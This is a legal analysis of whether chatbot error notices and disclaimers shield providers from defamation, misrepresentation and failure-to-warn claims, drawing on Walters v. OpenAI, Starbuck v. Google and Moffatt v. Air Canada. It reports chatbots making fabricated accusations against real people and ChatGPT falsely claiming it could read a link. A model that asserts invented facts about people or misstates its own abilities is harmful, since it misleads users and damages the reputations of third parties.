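# Disclaimers and Hallucination Warnings as Liability Defenses: Walters v. OpenAI and Moffatt v. Air Canada

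## Chatbot errors and what a disclaimer can do in law

AI chatbots sometimes give false answers in fluent prose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all post error notices, which are general statements that their chatbots may give wrong answers. The legal effect of these notices when a wrong answer harms someone is less clear, and two decisions have shaped most of the discussion. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for the maker of ChatGPT in a defamation case, partly because of its error notices. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made an airline pay for its chatbot's misstatement. Neither was a failure-to-warn case, in which a plaintiff claims that a defendant is liable for harm because it gave no adequate warning of a foreseeable risk.

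### Why language models hallucinate

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, generates and presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

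Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spellings, but birthdays follow none, so for each person the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misjudging whether a given statement is valid. A model must therefore make errors where it cannot learn to tell valid statements from invalid ones, even if the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

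Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests counteract it by rewarding guesses. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucinations persist in state-of-the-art models despite remedies such as letting the model look things up. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, the most accurate model in autumn 2026 answered 68% of the questions correctly. The other 32% were not all hallucinations, since a model can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis therefore reports a separate hallucination rate, the share of non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals.

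A provider can foresee hallucinations in general but not any particular one. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in *Walters*, relies on an expert who called it "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a model might make this kind of error. An error notice is similarly general, since it applies to every answer and doesn't help the reader tell which one is wrong.

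### Where the notices appear

The terms of use contain the fullest wording. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, users agree that "Output may not always be accurate" and that nobody should rely on it "as a sole source of truth or factual information". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which govern the chatbot Claude, warn that outputs "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate", because detail makes them convincing, and that users should not rely on them "without independently confirming their accuracy". Microsoft's *Copilot Terms of Use* (2025) contained the line "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only". Microsoft has since agreed that this line needs updating, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.

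Help pages are often blunter. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google says that "Gemini can hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual".

Other notices appear closer to the conversation. When ChatGPT was new, OpenAI showed a warning on the sign-up and log-in screens. In 2023 it also displayed this line directly below the text box: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Google now shows a similar persistent footnote, which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it."

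A caution can also appear in the answer itself. In the exchange behind *Walters*, ChatGPT first replied that it had no internet access and could not read the document the user had linked to. Such a caution concerns one request, so it gives the reader a specific reason for doubt. It is also the only kind likely to be copied along with the answer. If a user pastes an answer into an email, the recipient sees neither the line under the text box nor the terms of use.

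### One notice, five legal uses

A hypothetical case helps separate the legal questions. Nora Pell has booked a $400 pottery course and asks a general-purpose chatbot about the studio. The chatbot answers that Owen Tarrant, who teaches there, was convicted of stealing from a former employer, and that the studio gives full refunds up to the day before a course begins. Both statements are hallucinations. Tarrant has no criminal record, and the studio gives no refunds in the two weeks before a course. Expecting a refund, Nora waits until three days before the course to cancel and loses her $400. She also repeats the claim about Tarrant to a friend, who stops taking private lessons from him.

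Nora accepted the provider's terms when she opened her account, and the error notice was on her screen as she read the answer. Tarrant has never used the chatbot. The friend heard only what Nora told her. If the provider has harmed anyone in the legal sense, it has harmed two people, and only one of them saw the notice.

A sentence such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" could matter in five ways, and each depends on a different person's position.

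| Legal use of the notice | What the court asks | Whose position counts |
|---|---|---|
| It changes how a reader understands the statement | Would a reasonable reader take the words as fact? | The reader's (Nora) |
| It makes reliance unreasonable | Would a sensible person have acted without checking? | That of the person who acted (Nora) |
| It discharges a duty to warn | Did the provider tell people enough about the risk? | That of anyone the provider had to warn |
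| It excludes liability by contract | Did the claimant agree to give up the claim, and will the law enforce that? | The claimant's |
| It serves as evidence of care or knowledge | What did the provider know, and what did it do about it? | The provider's |

### Defamation: Tarrant's claim

In its memorandum, OpenAI sets out the elements of defamation in Georgia. The defendant must have published a false statement of fact with the required degree of fault, and the plaintiff must be entitled to damages. Publishing means communicating the statement to someone other than the person it describes. Communicating it to Nora alone might be enough, although OpenAI argued early in *Walters* that ChatGPT's output was not publication at all.

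The words must also have a defamatory meaning, which means that a reader could reasonably take them as stating damaging facts about the plaintiff. The notice affects this part of Tarrant's claim most directly, because the provider would argue that Nora, with a warning in front of her, could not reasonably have read the answer as a factual report about him.

Eugene Volokh, an American legal scholar, doubts that a warning alone can protect a chatbot's provider from libel liability. Writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, he compares ChatGPT with a hypothetical newspaper, the *Daily Tattler*, that warns readers its reports are only rumour and may be inaccurate. He says the newspaper would still be liable under standard libel law. The disagreement is over whether a warning stops a statement from being an assertion or only makes it less certain. Volokh's position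 looks stronger when the provider has only the warning to rely on, because someone who thinks it fairly likely that a man is a thief will probably avoid him, and defamation law exists to address that injury. The provider's argument is stronger when the answer also contains contradictions or its own cautions, as it did in *Walters*.

Fault is a separate element, and the notice serves as evidence on it. Tarrant is a private person, so in Georgia he would have to show negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure would have to show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A provider can point to its warnings as a precaution, and the law firm Haynes Boone reports that the judge in *Walters* gave them weight on this point.

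But the same words are also an admission. Google tells users that Gemini may give inaccurate responses "about people", and Microsoft says it cannot promise that Copilot's responses will not defame anyone. Tarrant's lawyer could quote either line to show that a harm like his was foreseeable. It is also somewhat awkward to count the notice as care towards Tarrant, because he benefits only if Nora follows the notice's request to check.

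An admission of this kind is not enough to prove actual malice, because a company can know that its chatbot sometimes errs without knowing that a particular sentence is false. Volokh tentatively argues in *Large Libel Models* that a claimant might meet the standard by telling the company about the specific falsehood, if the company then refuses to act and its software keeps producing the statement. A general disclaimer would be a poor defense to that claim, because the company would already know which statement was false.

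### Negligent misrepresentation: Nora's claim

Nora's complaint is that she acted on bad information. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information to someone to whom the speaker owes care, who reasonably relies on it and who suffers loss. Courts divide it up in slightly different ways, but Nora would in substance have to prove all of the following:

- the provider owed her a duty of care in what it told her;
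- the information was false or misleading;
- the provider was careless in giving it;
- she relied on it, and a sensible person in her position would have done so too;
- the reliance cost her money.

An error notice matters most to the question of reliance. Nora's provider had told her to check, and she could have found the rule on the studio's website in a minute or two. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises treating ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source", and advice like this weakens her position further. Her best reply is that the notice did not single out the refund rule as doubtful, and that a person who had to verify every answer would have little use for a chatbot. That reply has some force, but less when the check is easy and $400 depends on it.

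The notice can also affect whether the provider owes a duty of care. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the English case that established liability for careless statements of this kind, a bank avoided liability because it had given its credit reference "without responsibility". A chatbot provider could similarly argue that it never accepted responsibility for the accuracy of an answer about another company's refund policy.

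Both arguments weaken if the studio runs the chatbot on its own website. The studio knows its refund rule, put the chatbot there to answer customers, and benefits when they trust it. Nora would then have good reason to take the answer as the studio's own, which is close to the situation in *Moffatt*.

### Failure to warn

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant has to show that the product or activity carried a risk the defendant knew or should have known about, that the defendant had a duty to warn of it, that the defendant gave no warning or an inadequate one, and that a proper warning would probably have prevented the harm.

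In this claim, the law requires the provider to give a warning, and the dispute is over whether a notice this general is adequate. In the other two claims, the notice is one of several facts that bear on what Nora understood or did. The notice could also matter to causation in this claim. If Nora ignored the line under the text box, the provider will say she would have ignored a better one. Posting the notice also makes it hard for the provider to deny that it foresaw the risk, since it would not have warned of a risk it had never considered.

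The pottery case fits this claim poorly because American product liability law generally leaves purely financial loss to contract and other torts, so Nora's $400 would probably fall outside it. A wrong drug dose that put her in hospital would be a more typical case. Tarrant's situation fits even less well, because a warning works by letting people protect themselves, and no wording on Nora's screen would have let him do that.

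### Exclusion clauses and people outside the contract

An exclusion clause is a contract term by which a party limits or refuses liability. It usually appears in the same document as the error notice, and can even appear in the same sentence, as when OpenAI has users accept outputs at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat them as a sole source of truth. Unlike the notice, which informs Nora, the clause takes away a claim she might otherwise win.

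How much it takes away depends on the provider. OpenAI accepts no liability for indirect and consequential losses and caps the rest at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic accepts no liability for direct losses either, with a fallback cap of $100 or six months' fees. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) set the cap at $200 or a year's fees and leave liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct unlimited. On a free account, Nora could recover at most $200 of her $400, even if she proved her whole case. All three companies apply these limits only as far as the law permits, and some jurisdictions do not permit them.

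None of this applies to Tarrant, who has not agreed to anything. A contract binds the people who make it, and OpenAI describes its terms as an agreement between itself and the user. Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that even if users waive their own rights, a disclaimer cannot operate as a contractual waiver of liability to the person defamed. The notice may still damage Tarrant's case because it would have affected how Nora read the answer.

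The contract may still determine who ultimately pays him. Microsoft and Anthropic both require ordinary users to indemnify them, which means covering the company's losses from claims connected with their use of the chatbot. OpenAI and Google require this only of businesses and organisations. If a court enforced such a term against a consumer, Tarrant could win against the provider, and the provider could then recover its losses from Nora.

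The situation changes again if the person described is also a user. Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. According to Haynes Boone, the court sent the dispute to arbitration at Microsoft's request. Arbitration depends on an agreement to arbitrate, even when the complaint is about output shown to other people. OpenAI's arbitration clause extends to any claim "arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services". If Tarrant had once opened an account to plan a holiday, his provider would probably argue that its terms covered him too.

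## The role of disclaimers in Walters v. OpenAI

A chatbot falsely accused Mark Walters of dishonesty in an answer to somebody else, much as happened to Owen Tarrant in the pottery example. Walters, who hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights, sued OpenAI in June 2023 for defamation alone, so the court did not have to consider any duty to warn. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which a court can give without a trial when no material fact is in genuine dispute. Because this is a trial-court order, it does not bind any other court.

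### Frederick Riehl's session on 3 May 2023

Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, read the accusation. He had been Walters' friend for more than ten years and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an advocacy group. On 3 May 2023, SAF sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State, and sent Riehl a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI gives the more detailed account of what Riehl did next. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters mostly disputes what Riehl believed.

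Riehl had used ChatGPT for about four months and had seen it give answers he called "flat-out fictional". He had accepted the terms of use twice, most recently that day, when he bought a subscription. The terms warned of output that "does not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and advised users to evaluate its accuracy. A shorter warning stayed on the screen below the text box.

Riehl began by pasting sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation, entered only the link instead of the text, and asked ChatGPT to list the accusations. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and ChatGPT replied that it could not read any documents. Riehl entered the link again. This time ChatGPT replied as if it had reviewed the document, and its summary described embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and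 chief financial officer of SAF. Riehl saw at once that this was not the Ferguson complaint. He asked whether ChatGPT could read the link, and it answered "yes" and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. When Riehl asked for more, ChatGPT eventually produced the full text of a complaint in a non-existent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, supposedly brought by SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb.

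Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had given, but it belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that it had no information from after September 2021. His business partner suggested checking with Gottlieb, who told Riehl that the story was "completely made up". According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Riehl testified that he had worked out within about ninety minutes that the output was untrue. He published nothing about it. The next day, he and Walters both re-entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

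The order of events affects how much weight each caution deserves. Before making the accusation, ChatGPT said it could not access the internet, but it later contradicted this twice, first by summarising the document and then by saying it could read the link. The knowledge cutoff came up only after Riehl had read the accusation. Only the general error notices were in place throughout and never contradicted in the conversation.

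### The three grounds of the decision

Judge Cason gave three independent reasons for ruling against Walters, and any one of them would have been enough.

She held first that the output had no defamatory meaning. In a passage quoted in Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she wrote that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have concluded that it communicated "actual facts". She relied on the terms of use and the other error notices, ChatGPT's replies about the link and the cutoff, and Riehl's experience of fictional answers. She also relied on his having the real complaint and soon concluding that the output was false.

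Those last facts might have been enough even without a warning from OpenAI, because they gave Riehl good reason to distrust the answer. He already had the document he wanted summarized, and the answer plainly described something else. As a board member, he also knew that Walters had never managed SAF's money.

The second ground was fault. The court found that Walters was a public figure, at least on this subject, so he had to prove actual malice. It found that he could not prove even negligence. The court counted the warnings as evidence of care, alongside OpenAI's technical work to reduce hallucinations, which OpenAI's expert called "industry-leading". But Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut the expert. He told the court that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI's memorandum has a section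 on that point. Because he offered so little evidence, he would probably have lost on fault even if the warnings had been much weaker.

The third ground was damages. Walters admitted at his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, that he was not claiming to have been harmed. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The court also refused presumed damages, which the law sometimes awards without proof of loss, because Walters had admitted that he suffered no harm and because the accusation involved a matter of public concern, so he would have had to prove actual malice. The warnings were relevant to this ground only because they contributed to the finding on malice.

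The error notices contributed to the decision, but the result did not depend on them. Goldman, who is scathing about the lawsuit, concludes that the opinion offers only limited insight into when the makers of AI models might be liable. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, likewise finds the outcome hard to dispute on its facts. She expects the harder cases to involve more reliance on the output, wider circulation and real damage to someone's reputation.

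### The argument about defamatory meaning

The court's reasoning on the first ground can be set out in five steps.

1. Words are defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand them as describing actual facts about the plaintiff.
2. What a reader could reasonably understand depends on context, including any cautions from the publisher.
3. Riehl's context included the general error notices, ChatGPT's replies about the link and the cutoff, and his own copy of the complaint.
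4. A reasonable reader in that position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.
5. The output therefore did not communicate actual facts about Walters.

Both sides accept the first step. On the second, OpenAI cites four decisions from outside Georgia in which cautious language helped defeat a defamation claim. Walters answers that none of them binds a Georgia court and that they concerned opinions, predictions or advice. In one of these cases, the writer hedged the particular claim by predicting that an audit "should prove" fraud. ChatGPT stated flatly that Walters was the defendant, and the hedge was in a notice that applied to everything it generated. The audit case is still the most useful of the four to OpenAI, because the New York court also pointed to a disclaimer about the accuracy of the whole report.

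Walters relies on *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 decision of the Georgia Court of Appeals. As Walters reads it, a publisher cannot escape liability merely by labelling a text "fiction" or "a novel". In his view, the court should deny the defendant summary judgment if the challenged passages, in context, could reasonably be understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Walters adds that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, so its users have more reason to expect facts than readers of a novel do.

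On this reading, *Smith* makes it very hard to argue that an error notice settles the question of meaning by itself. An error notice seems even weaker than a fiction label, which at least tells readers that the author is not trying to report facts. But *Smith* also directs courts to consider context, and the context in Riehl's case was unusually bad for Walters. Judge Cason's result is compatible with *Smith* if it rests on everything Riehl knew, but would be much harder to reconcile if it rested on the notice below the text box alone.

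The parties also disputed what Riehl believed. OpenAI quotes him as knowing that "something was off" and that he could not trust ChatGPT. Walters quotes the same deposition to argue the opposite. Riehl called the statements "very convincing", said that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point", and testified that he did not know they were false until he spoke to Gottlieb. He also said that he had disbelieved the reply about internet access because ChatGPT then made convincing statements that it did have access.

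These accounts are more compatible than either side suggests. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that Riehl at one point suspected that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. He could have known that the output did not describe the Ferguson complaint and still have wondered whether his friend was an embezzler. OpenAI responds that no reasonable user would have read the output that way. That may be right, but it does not address what Riehl himself believed.

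The court nevertheless held that Riehl did not believe the output. On summary judgment a court must view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, and on that standard his testimony looks like a matter for a jury. The holding may depend partly on when the court judged his understanding. Quinn Emanuel reports that the reasonable-reader standard the court applied allows "time for reflection". The court could therefore consider the cutoff notice and Riehl's checks, although both came after he had read the accusation and a reader who stopped after the first answer would have had neither.

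The weakest part of the reasoning is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. People verify statements because they take them to be claims of fact that could be true. Riehl's call to Gottlieb suggests that he understood what the output asserted about Walters and wanted to know whether it was true. As in Volokh's newspaper example, the warnings may have made the accusation less credible, but it was still an assertion. The court's conclusion is easier to defend on the narrower ground that Riehl had the document and could see that the summary was wrong.

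How widely the reasoning applies depends on how much weight courts give the words "in Riehl's position". Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to negate liability, such litigation is "moot", since the major chatbots all display them. Quinn Emanuel calls the grounds narrow and contrasts the case with a Minnesota solar company's pending claim over Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with search results. The company alleges that the summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers then cancelled contracts. Unlike Riehl, those customers had no complaint to compare with the summary, which appeared beside cited sources.

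The same notice could also become a weaker defense over time. Tedone expects users to treat AI output as authoritative more often, despite disclaimers, as trust in the systems grows. A court would then find it harder to assume that a reasonable user discounts the answer.

### Warnings as evidence about fault

Walters' most direct use of the warnings was to argue that OpenAI knew it was circulating false statements, because it constantly reminded users that ChatGPT produced them. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue before telling it. He also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

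The court distinguished general knowledge of error from awareness that a particular statement is false. The test under Georgia law is "subjective awareness of probable falsity" at the time of publication. If one answer in ten is wrong, the provider knows that it will publish many false statements, but it also has reason to think that any given answer is probably true. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received would probably be false. OpenAI's staff had not seen it, and nobody had told the company about it before Walters sued.

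Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would impose strict liability, meaning liability however careful the defendant had been. Under that standard, she reasoned, no developer could operate a language model without being liable for every mistake.

Walters might have had a better chance with a narrower argument about requests to summarize links. ChatGPT could not open links, so any summary it gave of a linked document would be guesswork unless the user had also supplied the text. OpenAI could foresee false answers to such requests much more confidently than errors in general. It might also have been able to prevent them, since ChatGPT's first reply to Riehl was a correct refusal. New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic, which filed a brief as an outside party,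 made a roughly similar argument. It urged the judge to ask whether an alternative design would have prevented the alleged violation, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). Evidence of a workable alternative might have helped fill the gap in Walters' negligence case, although he would still have had to overcome the finding that he was a public figure.

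OpenAI also used the warnings to argue that it had taken care and so had not been reckless. This is in some tension with its argument about meaning. OpenAI says that Riehl should have recognised the output as unreliable, but also that nobody at OpenAI had reason to think it was probably false. Both can be true if Riehl's doubts came from the complaint, which he had and OpenAI's staff did not have in front of them. The tension is greater if his doubts were supposed to come from the general notices, because OpenAI wrote those and knew their contents.

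OpenAI also argued that Walters had to identify particular people at the company who acted with actual malice. Walters objected that this requirement would protect any publisher that replaced its writers with a machine. The court did not have to decide how the rule applies to automated speech, because Walters had no evidence of what anyone knew. The question is more pressing when the person defamed has repeatedly complained to the company.

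### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says he did complain repeatedly. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault and invented criminal convictions. Google relied heavily on *Walters* when it asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Adams refused on 24 July in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

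Google first argued that Starbuck had not shown that any reader was or could reasonably have been misled. Adams held that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so the part of *Walters* that relied on Riehl's own belief does not apply there. As for the reasonable reader, she called *Walters* "inapposite" because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, when the parties had exchanged evidence, and so knew who had read the output and what that person had seen.

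The people who read the AI's false statements about Starbuck are still largely unidentified. He alleges that two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them, and that the outputs also reached his children and colleagues. He also alleges that, according to the AI's own output, 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a chatbot that he accused of constant fabrication. Adams accepted the figure for now because a Delaware court at this stage must accept a plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed.

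Google also argued that its warnings made it unreasonable for anyone to rely on the outputs and negated any inference of malice. Adams did not decide this. The complaint did not mention a disclaimer, Google had not attached one as an exhibit, and she declined to take its contents as established. She could not tell what the disclaimer said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. OpenAI had proved most of these facts about Riehl.

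The evidence of Google's knowledge could be very different from the evidence of OpenAI's knowledge in *Walters*. Starbuck alleges that he posted complaints addressed to Google and its executives in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs is dated 14 August. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible could have acted but did not, Starbuck would have the kind of claim that Volokh proposed in *Large Libel Models*. But Adams had not seen the letters, and Starbuck still has to prove what they contained and who read them.

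His second, stranger theory is that Google engineered its AI to defame him, and his evidence is that the AI said so when asked. Adams called the theory "sensational" but let it proceed, noting that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a September commentary by Clay Calvert (2026), singles out the same theory. The theory seems much less promising than the letters, since a chatbot's account of its maker's motives could easily be another hallucination.

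Like Starbuck, Walters survived a motion to dismiss. OpenAI argued, among other things, that Riehl could not have understood the output as defamatory, but in January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue without giving reasons. Walters still lost sixteen months later, after OpenAI had questioned him and Riehl under oath.

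## Reliance on a company's own chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt acted on an answer about Air Canada's refund policy from the chatbot on the airline's own website. This puts the case closer to Nora Pell's lost $400 than to the complaints of Walters and Starbuck, which concerned what a chatbot had told other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay. Moffatt had not named the legal basis for the claim, so Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. He did not consider whether Air Canada had a duty to warn anyone about its chatbot.

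### The chatbot's answer and the linked page

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, which Moffatt kept in a screenshot, customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", using a refund form.

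The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where Air Canada stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after the customer had finished travelling. Rivers does not record whether Moffatt opened the page.

Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and an agent quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the agent said anything about applying for it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt then applied for the reduced fare on 17 November.

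Moffatt and Air Canada then exchanged emails for months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The representative also pointed out the link. The airline still did not pay the refund.

### Duty, care, reliance and loss

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and customer. The duty required Air Canada to take reasonable care that its representations were accurate and not misleading, and he found that it had not done so. He accepted that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, which was consistent with the evidence that Moffatt had looked into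 the discount beforehand and pursued it afterwards.

Rivers gave the least support for his finding on care. He did not identify what Air Canada should have done differently, and he had no evidence about how the chatbot was built or tested. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, calls this lack of explanation unfortunate. He suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the system, since an answer can be inaccurate without being negligent. DLA Piper's commentary *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend towards courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what the chatbots on their websites say.

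Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care rather than strict liability, which Judge Cason also refused to impose on OpenAI in *Walters*. Air Canada offered nothing to show that it had taken reasonable care. The airline was also in a much better position than OpenAI to prevent the error. It had written the bereavement policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it, whereas OpenAI had no comparable record of the facts about Mark Walters.

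Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare for the same flights. This in effect gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total was $812.02.

The damages appear to be $20 too low. Rivers' itemized figures add up to $1,640.36 for the tickets Moffatt bought and $969.48 for the same flights at the reduced fare, a difference of $670.88. He instead used $1,630.36 and $979.48, and each error lowered the award by $10.

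### Air Canada's three defenses

Air Canada argued first that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers' account of what the argument implied, though commentators often attribute it to the airline, as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* does. He answered that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it appeared on a static page or in a chat.

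The argument would have been weak even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was an agent, because a company is generally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. Courts had also rejected similar arguments about older software. Barry Sookman cites a British Columbia judge who wrote that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question" and a 1972 American case in which the court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had made.

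California has since barred a version of this defense by statute. AB 316, enacted in 2025, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to DLA Piper, these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others). An error notice therefore remains useful, because a company can still argue that the customer ignored it.

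Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that one was accurate and the other was not.

Air Canada's best point on the facts was that the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. But readers ordinarily follow a link for more detail, not because they suspect that the sentence containing it is wrong. A customer who already had a deadline and the name of a form could sensibly have seen no need to click. The page was also less clear on these facts than Air Canada suggested. It ruled out claims made after travel was complete, but Moffatt first applied the day before flying home, when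 the travel was arguably not complete, although Rivers did not discuss this.

Finally, Air Canada relied on its domestic tariff, the airline's terms for flights within Canada. It told the tribunal what it said the tariff provided but did not submit the relevant part. Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know to produce a contract it relies on, so Air Canada had not proved a contractual defense. He therefore did not decide whether the terms covered a chatbot's mistakes or whether the airline could enforce them against a consumer.

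### What the decision does not establish

*Moffatt* did not decide whether error notices protect companies, although it is sometimes taken to show that they do not. Rivers mentions no such notice, and if there was one near the chat, Air Canada did not rely on it. Barry Sookman notes that the airline also did not appear to rely on any website terms disclaiming liability, even though companies commonly use such terms for AI systems.

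Rivers also did not find that the chatbot was a language model. He noted that Air Canada had provided no information about its nature, and described a chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a user's input. Some commentary assumes much more, such as Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, subtitled "Airline Has to Honor a Refund Policy Its Chatbot Fabricated". McMillan more cautiously suggests that the chatbot may have followed an inaccurate or outdated script. Sookman later added an update citing a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that Air Canada's chatbot did not use AI. The date also makes a script more plausible, since Moffatt's chat was nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

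If the chatbot did follow a script, its mistake was not a hallucination. Every customer who asked the same question would probably have received the same wrong answer, and the airline could have fixed it by rewriting a sentence. Carelessness is much easier to infer from such an error than from one that a language model produces once and may never repeat.

The decision also has little authority. The tribunal heard claims of up to $5,000, and its decisions do not bind courts or its own members. Rivers decided this one on written material, with Moffatt self-represented and an employee representing Air Canada. Paul Daly explains in an email discussion among private-law scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), that parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers. That may partly account for how little the airline developed its arguments. Another participant, Steve Hedley,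 calls the legal analysis "rather superficial". Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but that does not give Rivers' reasoning the weight of a court's.

The decision so far seems to have had more influence through commentary than through later rulings. DLA Piper wrote in June 2026 that no similar case appeared to have been decided in the United States.

### The same chat with an error notice

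If Air Canada had displayed "answers may be wrong" beside the chat, it could have argued that it owed no duty of care for the chatbot's answers, or that Moffatt should not have relied on them.

For the argument about duty, Air Canada would have cited *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*. An advertising agency had enquired about a client through its own bank, and Heller, another bank, gave a credit reference free of charge. The client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that Heller owed the agency no duty of care because it had disclaimed responsibility in the same letter as the reference.

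Air Canada's imagined notice is weaker partly because it warns that an answer could be wrong without disclaiming responsibility for a careless one. A customer could accept that any source makes mistakes and still expect the airline to take reasonable care over its own fares. The notice is also weaker because Heller was doing a favour for a business with which it had no other dealings, while Air Canada was selling a ticket to a consumer. Rivers based the duty on that relationship, which a notice beside the chat would not have changed.

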